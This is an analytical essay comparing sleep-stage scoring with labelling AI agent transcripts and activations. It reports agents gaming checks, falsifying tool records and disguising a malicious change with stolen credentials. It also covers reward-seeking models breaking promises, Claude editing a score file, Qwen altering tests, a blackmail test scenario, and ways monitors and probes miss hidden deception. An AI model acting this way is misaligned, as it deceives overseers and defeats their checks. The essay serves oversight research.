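Each agent received between three and four tags on average. An analysis agent also chose one main reason for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other runs for about 30. Although 89 agents had mentioned solutions or other runs, the main reasons alone would suggest that most agents had little interest in them. Wijk and colleagues consider the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's record for its solution or for clues about the scorer.

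The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and they report no agreement figure. The 97 probably does show that interest in the scorer was widespread. The split between 60 and 30 is much less certain, because it depends on how one model chose between two reasons that most agents had expressed together.

### A reader that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, had also taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. The rater could therefore share habits with the system it was judging, which is a different problem from sleep scorers sharing habits with each other.

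In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call its account "substantially misleading". They then asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

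Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either analysis agent had intentionally played down the deception. They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so they worry that their report may be too charitable. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but people could not have read so much material in the time available.

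The reader may not have interpreted the transcripts charitably because it shared an origin with the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. A model from another company might have been just as easily persuaded by an agent's account of itself, and having such a model read the same transcripts would help settle this. The second analysis agent was a poor test because a second copy of a model is likely to repeat the first one's bias.

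If the model reading the logs favours innocent explanations, that bias distorts some findings more than others. The investigators report that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. But the scans behind this finding came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model with that bias would tend to find few cases however many there were. An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified tool records.

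The investigators checked some of the model's work by reading passages themselves, mostly ones the model had selected. Reading those can reveal false alarms, but not deceptive passages the model missed. They also read some passages chosen at random. This is a better way to find missed cases, though a small sample will rarely contain a rare behaviour.

### When a label becomes a reward

Labels can also change a record through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program, person or LLM judge grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a label such as "false report, failure noted" lowers the score, the model can improve its score by reporting honestly or by removing whatever led the grader to choose that label.

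Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in which a test fails, and training penalises only that one label. The table shows two possible results.

| | Before training | The agent learns to admit failures | The agent learns not to mention them in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't claim that the tests passed | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| False report, failure noted | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| False report, no sign that the agent noticed | 10 | 10 | 35 |

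In both cases, the count for the penalised label falls from 30 to 5, and kappa could be perfect throughout. In the first case, false reports fall from 40 to 15. In the second, there are still 40 false reports, and reviewers have lost most of the evidence that the agent knew about the failures.

Whether a model would take the second route depends partly on whether it pursues the grader's approval or what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call pursuing the grader's approval reward-seeking. The two aims are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not have worked, because a model can disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

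They instead trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that only wanted to please its developers might otherwise assume that they wanted whatever the grader rewarded. The researchers then compared how often each copy put the task before honesty:

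gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership favours it and the grader opposes it

Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

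The late version might have absorbed the documents better in general. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership. Across 14 evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

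The experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes the grader wants. A reviewer who tested only the copy with the 9% rate could label every run correctly and still have a poor idea of what the model would do under a different grader. The experiment didn't use reviewers' labels as a reward, so it can't show how quickly labels used that way would lose their value.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the researchers warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward, and leave its preferences as they were. The chain of thought would reveal some of these cases but not all. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but reasoned about the grader in only 30% to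 32%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contained such an action without the reasoning. (Activations might reveal more, but they need their own tests.)

### Sleep safeguards and a subject that responds

In a sleep laboratory, channels are independent if a fault in one sensor leaves the others intact. Independent channels still help when labelling an agent's behaviour, but their independence depends mainly on whether the agent can write to the record. The model produces both the final message and the chain of thought, and the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can sometimes change the tool record too.

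The message board gave the investigators a second record to compare with the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and had analysis agents look for the action that wrote each one. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. An earlier round was even more useful because it showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts then, and could trace just three of 15 messages about the attack to an author. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set.

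Tracing messages can reveal that a transcript is missing, but it won't necessarily reveal a false tool result in a surviving transcript. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but can't rule it out. A log that the agent can't access, copied during the run, would be stronger evidence.

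Blind rescoring, in which a second rater works without seeing the first one's labels, still catches careless errors and differences in raters' habits. But it can't correct for a false recording, and extra reviewers won't help if they all read the same false tool result. Sending only low-confidence labels to a person could make matters worse, because a convincing forgery will get a high-confidence label and won't be sent for review.

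With agents, there is also a reason to blind the subject, which developers can do by not telling the agent which runs they will score or what the scorer looks for. But the ExploitGym agents worked out a scoring rule from a published paper and acted on it, although OpenAI wasn't using that rule. Secrecy may keep an agent from targeting the actual check, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing its behaviour because it expects to be checked.

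Feedback also needs more care when the recorded system can learn from it. In the trial by Ruehland and colleagues, reports on past performance brought sleep scorers into closer agreement without affecting the sleepers. When developers feed labels back to an agent, they train the system they are trying to measure. They can keep a separate check, such as an independent rerun of the tests, out of the reward and use it only for measurement. But if they keep adjusting the training until the agent does well on that check, the check becomes part of the training too.

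## What a sleep stage refers to beyond the label

When scorers agree that an epoch is N3, they may be recognising a distinct brain state, or they may only be applying the same convention. The manual can't settle this, because it defines each stage by the signals that scorers read. Researchers therefore look for differences between stages that aren't part of the definitions, such as how hard the sleeper is to wake.

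This outside evidence supports treating REM sleep as a separate state and N3 as deeper sleep than N2, but it gives much less support to the exact boundaries between the non-REM stages.

### How hard a sleeper is to wake

In *Covert Waking Brain Activity Reveals Instantaneous Sleep Depth* (2011), McKinney, Dang-Vu and colleagues played sounds such as traffic and a ringing telephone to 13 healthy sleepers over two nights. Each sound lasted ten seconds and started at 40 decibels. The researchers repeated it every 30 seconds, five decibels louder each time, until the EEG showed an arousal. At any given loudness, the risk of an arousal in N3 was 0.54 times the risk in N2. If sleepers in N2 had a 50% chance of sleeping through every sound up to a certain loudness, sleepers in N3 would have about a 69% chance.

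This test isn't fully independent of the stages, because an arousal is a change in the EEG. *Arousal thresholds during human tonic and phasic REM sleep* (2010) used behavioural responses to sound instead. During phasic REM, when the eyes move in bursts, people were about as hard to rouse as in the old stage 4. During tonic REM, the quieter stretches between bursts, they were about as easy to rouse as in stage 2. The EEGs of phasic and tonic REM still resembled each other more than either resembled the non-REM stage with a similar threshold. Scorers would therefore split REM sleep if they classified sleep by how hard people are to wake, but not if they used the EEG.

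Differences between people can be almost as large as differences between stages. In *Increased Evoked Potentials to Arousing Auditory Stimuli during Sleep*, 36 sleepers heard recordings of first names. An arousal or awakening followed within 15 seconds for 3.1% of the names in N2, 2.4% in REM sleep and 1.4% in N3. People who often remember their dreams reacted to 2.9% of the names, compared with 1.6% for people who rarely do. (Some of these arousals would have happened without a sound.)

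### What people report when someone wakes them

REM sleep became known as the dreaming stage because of experiments in the 1950s. In one large early study, people reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of those from non-REM sleep, according to Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* Across 35 studies from 1953 to 2000, the averages were 82% for REM sleep and 43% for non-REM sleep, and the non-REM figure had reached about 60% by the 1990s, so dreaming is a weaker outside marker for REM sleep than the early study suggested.

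Sleep presumably hadn't changed, but some researchers had started to ask "What was going through your mind?" instead of asking about dreams, so people also reported passing thoughts and experiences that were less visual. In the 69 more recent studies that Stucky reviewed, people also recalled less when they were woken by an alarm than when they were woken by hearing their name.

*A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) pooled 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. Reports of an experience became less likely as non-REM sleep deepened. They were most likely after N1, followed by REM sleep and then N2. It is less clear whether N2 and N3 differ. Stucky found similar shares of awakenings with nothing to report in N2 and N3, while *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives 58% for N2 and 77% for N3.

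Brain injuries can also affect dreaming and REM sleep separately. The review *What about dreams?* describes people who still recalled dreams after damage to regions that help generate REM sleep, and others who lost all dream recall after forebrain damage although their REM sleep was unaffected. Dreaming also continues when drugs suppress REM sleep. These findings make dreams a poor marker for REM sleep, but they strengthen the case that REM sleep is a real brain state, because it depends on particular brain regions and can be disrupted by injury or drugs without stopping dreaming.

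### Sleep depth without stages

The case for separate states is weaker within non-REM sleep, where depth seems to change gradually. Younes and colleagues developed a measure called the odds ratio product (ORP), which compares the strength of four EEG frequency bands every three seconds. A high score means the EEG is close to that of waking. *New insights and potential clinical implications of the odds ratio product* reports that scores fall after people go without sleep or have their sleep restricted, and rise as the night goes on. Both changes are consistent with ORP tracking a real process that makes sleep deeper when people need it more.

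ORP also predicts arousals. When researchers grouped epochs by ORP, it accounted for 98% of the variation between groups in how often an arousal or awakening occurred in the next epoch. This is a relationship between group averages, so ORP would predict individual arousals much less accurately.

Meulenbrugge, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ordinal Sleep Depth*, trained a neural network to place every three seconds of EEG on a scale from wakefulness (W) to deep sleep (N3). The network learned where to place N1 and N2 between them from 15,940 recordings. On 5,847 other recordings, the correlation between depth and the probability of an arousal was 0.994, compared with 0.923 for the odds ratio product (ORP). The researchers excluded REM sleep when fitting the scale because it has different physiological mechanisms and no natural place between waking and N3.

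The network learned sleep depth from technicians' stage labels and the order of the stages, so the labels must contain a good deal of information about depth. But the relationship between depth and arousals is nearly linear, so there is no obvious place to divide one stage from the next.

Sleep depth also varies within a stage. McKinney and colleagues found that sounds were more likely to disturb sleepers who had more alpha activity in the preceding ten seconds, even when the stage was the same. Alpha activity measured before a series of sounds also predicted arousals up to four minutes later. The pattern didn't hold in REM sleep.

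The lower risk of arousal in N3 doesn't justify putting the boundary at six seconds of slow waves. If the manual required five seconds or eight, sleepers in N3 would almost certainly still be harder to disturb than those in N2. To justify the six-second boundary, researchers would need to show that something changes abruptly at that point.

The AASM's task force applied a similar test when it merged stages 3 and 4 into N3, because it found no apparent biological reason to keep them apart. Leger and colleagues object that N3 now covers both epochs with 20% slow waves and epochs made up almost entirely of them, some of which resemble the EEG in coma. If they are right, the merger hides a difference in depth that could matter in disorders that arise from slow-wave sleep, such as sleepwalking.

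There is some evidence for a natural boundary between slow-wave sleep and the rest of non-REM sleep. Leger and colleagues describe a model by Guo and colleagues in which non-REM sleep has two stable states, depending on how closely brain activity is synchronised. Heart rate and breathing become steadier above a certain level of synchronisation, and suddenly fluctuate more when slow-wave sleep breaks down. Such a sudden change would be a good reason to treat slow-wave sleep as a separate stage, but it needn't occur where slow waves fill exactly 20% of an epoch.

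### People who say they were awake

Sleep can also vary across the brain. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain have shown wake-like activity in one region while another produces the slow waves of deep sleep. Researchers call this local sleep. A scorer gives the whole brain one label based on recordings from a few scalp electrodes, so the hypnogram can't show that some regions are closer to waking than others.

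Local sleep may help explain why people sometimes say they were awake when the recording shows sleep. Schneider, Fehér and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, used a vibrating bracelet to wake 30 people with insomnia and 30 good sleepers up to 12 times in a night and asked them, "Just now, were you awake or asleep?" They counted only the 559 awakenings that followed at least two minutes of scored non-REM sleep.

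On average, good sleepers said they had been awake before 49% of these awakenings and people with insomnia before 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were fairly certain of their answers. The scored stage didn't predict the answers, but people who said they had been awake had shown more fast EEG activity beforehand. The test of stage was weak because most of the awakenings came from N2.

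The true share of "awake" answers during scored sleep may be lower. Schneider and colleagues excluded another 225 awakenings because the person didn't respond to the bracelet, and some of those people were probably deeply asleep. If all of them would have said "asleep", the share across both groups would still be 38%, down from 53%.

These answers don't make the scored stages wrong, because the manual's definitions don't mention what a sleeper experiences. A person may also remember a train of thought and conclude that they were awake. But a doctor who tells a patient "you slept for seven hours" is using the hypnogram to answer a question about experience, and it is unreliable for that.

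The feeling of having slept deeply is another separate matter. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) woke 44 healthy adults from N2 sleep a total of 1,024 times. People recalled an experience in 42% of awakenings, felt they'd had one but couldn't recall it in 36%, and reported none in 22%. When the researchers asked more closely about that last group, people described a bare sense of being present in about half of the cases.

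People rated their sleep as shallowest after that bare sense of presence. They rated it much deeper after complete unconsciousness, and just as deep after dreams. Sleep also felt deeper as the night went on, although the physiological need for sleep was falling and sleep gets lighter over the night by ORP. An N2 label covers all these experiences, and "depth" can refer to how hard the person is to wake or to how deep the sleep felt.

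### Why the rules fail in intensive care

Scorers had far more trouble agreeing on sleep stages in intensive care than in any of the ordinary sleep studies described earlier. Reinke, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-rater disagreement in manual scoring of intensive care unit sleep data*, had two experts independently score 51,454 epochs from 17 patients at a Dutch hospital. The two agreed on 71% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.36.

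| Stage | Kappa | Hours per day, first scorer |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.46 | 13.98 |
| N1 | 0.13 | 1.22 |
| N2 | 0.32 | 6.15 |
| N3 | 0.26 | 2.66 |
| R | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, and the experts did agree on whether an epoch was R about 98% of the time. But the first expert found almost no REM sleep, so almost all the remaining 2%, about half an hour a day, must be epochs that only the second expert labelled R. A doctor who read the first expert's labels would conclude that these patients had lost REM sleep altogether, while a doctor who read the second's would see a small amount.

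In an earlier study that Reinke and colleagues cite, the same two people scored 17 ordinary patients with a kappa of 0.74 and 14 ventilated intensive-care patients with a kappa of only 0.19, so poor scorers are unlikely to explain the low agreement. The patients' condition seems to matter. Among the 17 Dutch patients, agreement was lower for those with more severe illness and for those who died within a year, though only four died.

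The AASM's rules work in healthy people because the EEG changes as they stop responding and become harder to wake. Scorers can therefore use one feature as a sign of the whole state. In critically ill people, illness and drugs can stop the EEG and behaviour from changing together.

*Characterisation of sleep in intensive care using 24-hour polysomnography* describes patients who produced slow waves while they appeared awake, with active muscles and moving eyes and limbs. By the usual criterion, six seconds of those waves are enough for N3, so these patients could be scored as deeply asleep. Other patients had no spindles or K-complexes, the features scorers need to identify N2. One patient's recording was impossible to score because alpha waves appeared on top of slow waves, probably because of antipsychotic drugs.

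Scoring is also harder when sweating, nursing care, electrical equipment or restlessness disturbs the recording, and Reinke and colleagues suspect that scorers sometimes mistook the resulting noise for a sign of waking. Each expert could also choose between two central EEG channels, so they may not always have been reading the same one. But the experts disagreed even about stages that are normally easy to tell apart, such as W and N3, and the researchers don't think noise fully explains this.

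They caution against simply declaring the rules inadequate, and suggest that the disagreement may be a sign of an underlying change in the patients' brains. The link with severity of illness fits that idea. Still, if slow waves no longer occur with unresponsiveness in a patient, a rule that treats them as proof of deep sleep is no longer justified for that patient, whatever the cause.

The experts could probably raise their kappa by agreeing on a convention, for instance that slow waves with open eyes always count as W. They would still need outside evidence that such patients are awake. The researchers couldn't provide it, because they didn't assess the patients' mental state and couldn't rely on the patients' accounts of their own sleep.

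### N3 as a test of whether agreement follows reality

In ordinary patients, the stages with the best independent evidence are mostly the ones scorers agree on. Scorers agree well on REM sleep, which has its own brain mechanisms, and on waking, when people can respond to questions. They agree least on N1, a brief transition with uncertain boundaries on both sides and vivid experiences much like those of REM sleep.

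N3 is the exception, since people in it are harder to wake and some recordings suggest that their heart rate and breathing are steadier. The review *Sleep medicine* considers the stages a poor measure of depth in general but accepts that N3 is usually deeper and more stable than N2. Yet the amount of N3 recorded can depend heavily on the scorer. Anderer and colleagues cite a study in which ten experts scored 70 nights. Averaged across the nights, the lowest of the experts' N3 totals was 4 minutes and the highest was 111.

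Scorers can disagree this much about a real difference in depth because the evidence supports the order of the stages but not where the boundary falls. Two scorers may agree that one epoch is deeper than another but disagree about whether either has the six seconds of slow waves needed for N3. The problem can be worse in older people, who have less deep sleep. In a study of 20 healthy people with an average age of 61, cited by Leger and colleagues, the share of one rater's N3 epochs that another rater also scored as N3 ranged from 45% to 99%.

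In intensive care, even the evidence that N3 is deep sleep is hard to interpret. *Sound level intensity severely disrupts sleep in ventilated ICU patients* found that noise affected N1, N2 and REM sleep but not N3, which continued even above 80 decibels. These patients may have been deeply asleep, or illness or drugs may have produced the slow waves, in which case noise might have little effect on the waves whether or not the patient was asleep. To tell which, staff would need to check whether patients with slow waves respond when someone speaks to them.

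For ordinary patients, software that measures slow waves could settle most disputes over the 20% limit, but the limit would remain just as arbitrary. A laboratory could instead report how many seconds of slow waves each epoch contains. Researchers could then test whether the risk of arousal falls steadily as slow waves increase or drops sharply at some point, and only a sharp drop would be a biological reason to put a boundary there.

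## Neural network activations as signals to be scored

Activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, look like a natural counterpart to the EEG. Trained scorers with a shared rulebook can turn an EEG, which records a brain's activity, into sleep stages. The argument by analogy is that trained raters with a rulebook should also be able to turn activations, which record a network's activity, into labels such as "deceiving the user".

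Scoring activations as sleep signals are scored works only if the network is in a state that the label describes and its activations add something to what the text already shows. People also have to be able to read the activations, and rules written for one model have to work on the next. Research in 2026 has made activations much easier to read, but the case for the other three conditions is weaker for models than for sleepers. However, researchers can run experiments on a network that nobody could run on a sleeping person.

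### Whether there is a state to label

Sleep researchers can check N3 against something outside the EEG, such as how hard the sleeper is to wake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack even a set of clear examples of AI deception to test a detector on. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

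One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be exploiting its owner's belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, the owner could act sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe something. Calling one of its answers strategic is a claim about what it would do in other situations, whereas a sleep scorer can label an epoch N2 without claiming anything about how the person would sleep elsewhere.

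Role-play makes the label even harder to apply. In one scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added stage directions about its posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and his co-authors asked several Google models whether they were likely to get such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no, though the question itself may have prompted some of that doubt.

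A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then very hard to persuade otherwise, whereas after a MASK scenario it almost always dropped its character once told that it could stop role-playing. A reviewer who assumed that Gemini still knew its own identity could therefore mislabel "I am Qwen" as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was simply obeying its instructions, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. But it might have been, since a pretence is also easier to end.

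They consider five ways around these problems.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods instead of deception | Falsehoods are easier to elicit | Someone still has to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | A stated intention to deceive is usually clear | Deception that the model never puts into words counts as honest |
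| Train a chosen belief into a model | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | They still have to check that the training worked |
| Study agents in realistic tasks | An agent's actions can contradict its words | Each action has more possible explanations |
| Train a detector on simple cases and hope it generalises | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without clear cases of strategic deception |

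Realistic tasks seem the most promising for agent traces. If reviewers know what an agent wants, they can infer some of its beliefs from what it does. That works fairly well for animals, which mostly want food, safety and mates. With a language model, reviewers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

Another option is to leave intent out of the definition. In *AI Deception* (2025), a signal is deceptive if it leads someone to form a belief and reasonably act on it in a way that benefits the system. Reviewers would then not have to judge motive. But the formal definition also requires the person's belief to differ from the system's, so reviewers still need to know what the system believes.

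None of this shows that models lack internal states. It does favour narrower labels, such as "registers that a test has failed", over "deceiving".

### What activations add to the text

A model's activations come from the same computation as its chain of thought and final message, so a single misreading of a test can affect all three. Their agreement is evidence of what the model took to be true, but it is not additional evidence about the test.

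The records are more informative when they differ. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. For each layer of the network, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The lens then gives every word a score:

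word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here *h* is the set of activations at one layer and *J* is the average effect of changing them. *W* converts final-layer activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the ones that the activations tend to make the model output.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, the model failed to find a bug in some code and invented one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it started to add the bug, before any word about deception appeared in its text. These cases show that the text can omit an assessment the model has made, but because they were selected from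 safety tests, they don't show how often this happens.

The words also need interpreting. "Fake" accompanied Opus 4.6's own fabrication, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it appeared while the model was reading false search results that someone else had planted. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it appeared when the model seemed to recognise an artificial test. A rule that labelled a model as deceiving whenever "fake" appeared would be wrong in two of these three cases.

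The Sonnet 4.5 test also shows how closely text and activations can be linked. The model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After researchers removed the activation patterns for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

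In this case the reasoning text reflected fairly faithfully what was happening inside the network. But the same internal patterns lay behind both the lens reading and the written remark, so a reviewer who finds both has little more evidence than one who finds only one. Some overlap between them is also expected because the lens is designed to detect things the model is ready to say. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that well-practised behaviour might bypass these patterns, so the absence of suspicious words doesn't show that an agent did nothing wrong.

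### How a probe learns from its labels

A probe reduces thousands of activations to one reading. To train one for deception, researchers label a set of transcripts as honest or deceptive, run them through the model and save the activations *a* at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight *w* to each activation, and a constant *b*, so that the total is high for the transcripts labelled deceptive and low for the others:

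reading = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

A further step usually converts the total into a probability. The same weights then give a reading for any new transcript.

Only the labels connect this procedure with deception. The fitted weights reflect whatever best separates the two groups, which may not be deception. Role-play is an obvious risk because it has its own signature. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the lens at the start of its turn, but not when it played its usual self.

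Suppose 1,000 transcripts are labelled "deceptive", of which 900 are role-play and 100 are real attempts to mislead a user. A probe that detects only fiction will find 90% of the labelled transcripts and could miss all 100 real attempts. Testing it on more transcripts labelled the same way won't reveal the problem. Smith and colleagues point out that labels taken from the chain of thought carry a similar risk, because a probe may learn to detect talk about deceiving. Random labelling mistakes tend to average out over a large training set, but a probe learns consistent ones, just as a sleep-scoring program learns its scorers' habits.

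Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, did not label any misbehaviour. They had three models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating. They then subtracted the average activations for the "well" stories from those for the "badly" stories to get a direction they call task badness. The reading is how far a model's activations point in that direction.

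They also tested the reading outside the stories by telling each model that its fix had failed the tests for the *N*th time and that the run had taken *M* seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds. Waking people provides a similar outside check for N3.

Even a strong reading from a model's activations may lead a rater to mislabel a step. *Verbalizable Representations* tested a model deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the model was asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, with nothing to cheat on, its activations at the start of the reply gave "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A rater who labelled that step deceptive would be wrong, though they might be right to worry about the model. Its activations had given the same words earlier in training, after it had read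 documents about cheating but before it was rewarded for cheating, so the words may partly reflect those documents.

### How readable single neurons are

Researchers turned to probes and other trained tools partly because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron in a language model is one unit within a layer and outputs a single number. Some neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. For example, researchers found a neuron in an image model that fired for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts.

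*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are readable. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using an older model and weaker tools, estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

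The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate that depends on how weak an activation the rater is willing to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A rater who ignores the weak activations will count one job, while a rater who includes them may count several. Cammarata gives this caveat and treats the figure as a rough guide. Sleep researchers would ask two people to describe the same neurons separately and see how often they agreed.

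Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well written descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because someone who knows that a neuron responds to the Titanic can rule out a random passage about tax, but may struggle with one about the Lusitania. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons mix meanings.

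*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron makes the same contribution, "John", for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, so a person who sees it fire can't tell which of the two subjects the model is dealing with.

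A sleep scorer works from about six channels, but a language model uses far too many neurons for a person to read through a whole agent run, even if each neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as the learned features that many researchers use instead. That helps a program trace a computation, but it still leaves too many neurons for a person to read.

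Software therefore has to select or combine them, and labels still help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

### Why the rules don't transfer easily between models

One sleep-scoring manual can serve almost everyone because human brains share a layout. Separately trained networks have no shared layout, so we can't infer what a neuron does in one model from what the neuron in the same position does in another.

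Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had to build the task-badness direction separately for each of their three models. The best layer for reading it was 51 in one, 40 in another and 16 in the third. The direction's relationship to cheating also differed between models.

| Model | Where they took the reading | Relationship to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Averaged over the agent's turn | Rises before the agent cheats |
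| Gemma-4-31B | Averaged over the agent's turn | Rises before cheating on one benchmark, but not on another |
| GPT-OSS-20B | At the start of the turn | High in runs that cheat and in runs that fail honestly |

A rule based on Qwen, such as treating a rising reading as a warning of cheating, would therefore mislead a reviewer of GPT-OSS. The researchers suggest that the models may differ because Qwen reasons at length, while GPT-OSS makes one tool call after another with little reasoning. Smith and colleagues similarly caution that deception tests may need adapting before they work on a second model.

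Further training can also change the readings within one model. *Verbalizable Representations* compared a model before and after its training as an assistant. Both versions processed a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the same word in the message, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for the earlier version, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the later one. A codebook for activations would therefore need retesting after each round of training.

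The general methods carry over better than the particular readings. Cammarata reports similar neuron results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't check this for models whose designs are secret.

### Changing a suspected state

Activations have some clear advantages over an EEG. A program can save them exactly, without the interference that loose electrodes and sweat cause in an EEG, and developers can run the same model on the same input repeatedly. They can also alter one pattern of activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A sleep researcher can play a sound or give a drug, but can't remove the slow waves from a sleeping brain without changing anything else.

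Researchers can create a state in a model and then test whether a method detects it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes planting the activation pattern for a known concept and asking the model about its internal state. In a test of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations*, the model's self-reports identified the planted concept 54% of the time.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used the same approach to find out whether task badness contributes to cheating. They gave Qwen coding tasks with contradictory tests, so an honest agent could only report that the task was impossible. In many runs, Qwen cheated by changing the tests. In those runs, the task-badness reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the cheating. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in the other runs.

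A simple threshold, like the six seconds of slow waves required for N3, wouldn't work here. Of the runs that never cheated, 73% at some point reached the level at which others typically cheated. The rise within a run was a better guide. Given one run that cheated and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 77% of the time.

The researchers then subtracted the task-badness direction from the activations during the run. On one task, the results were as follows.

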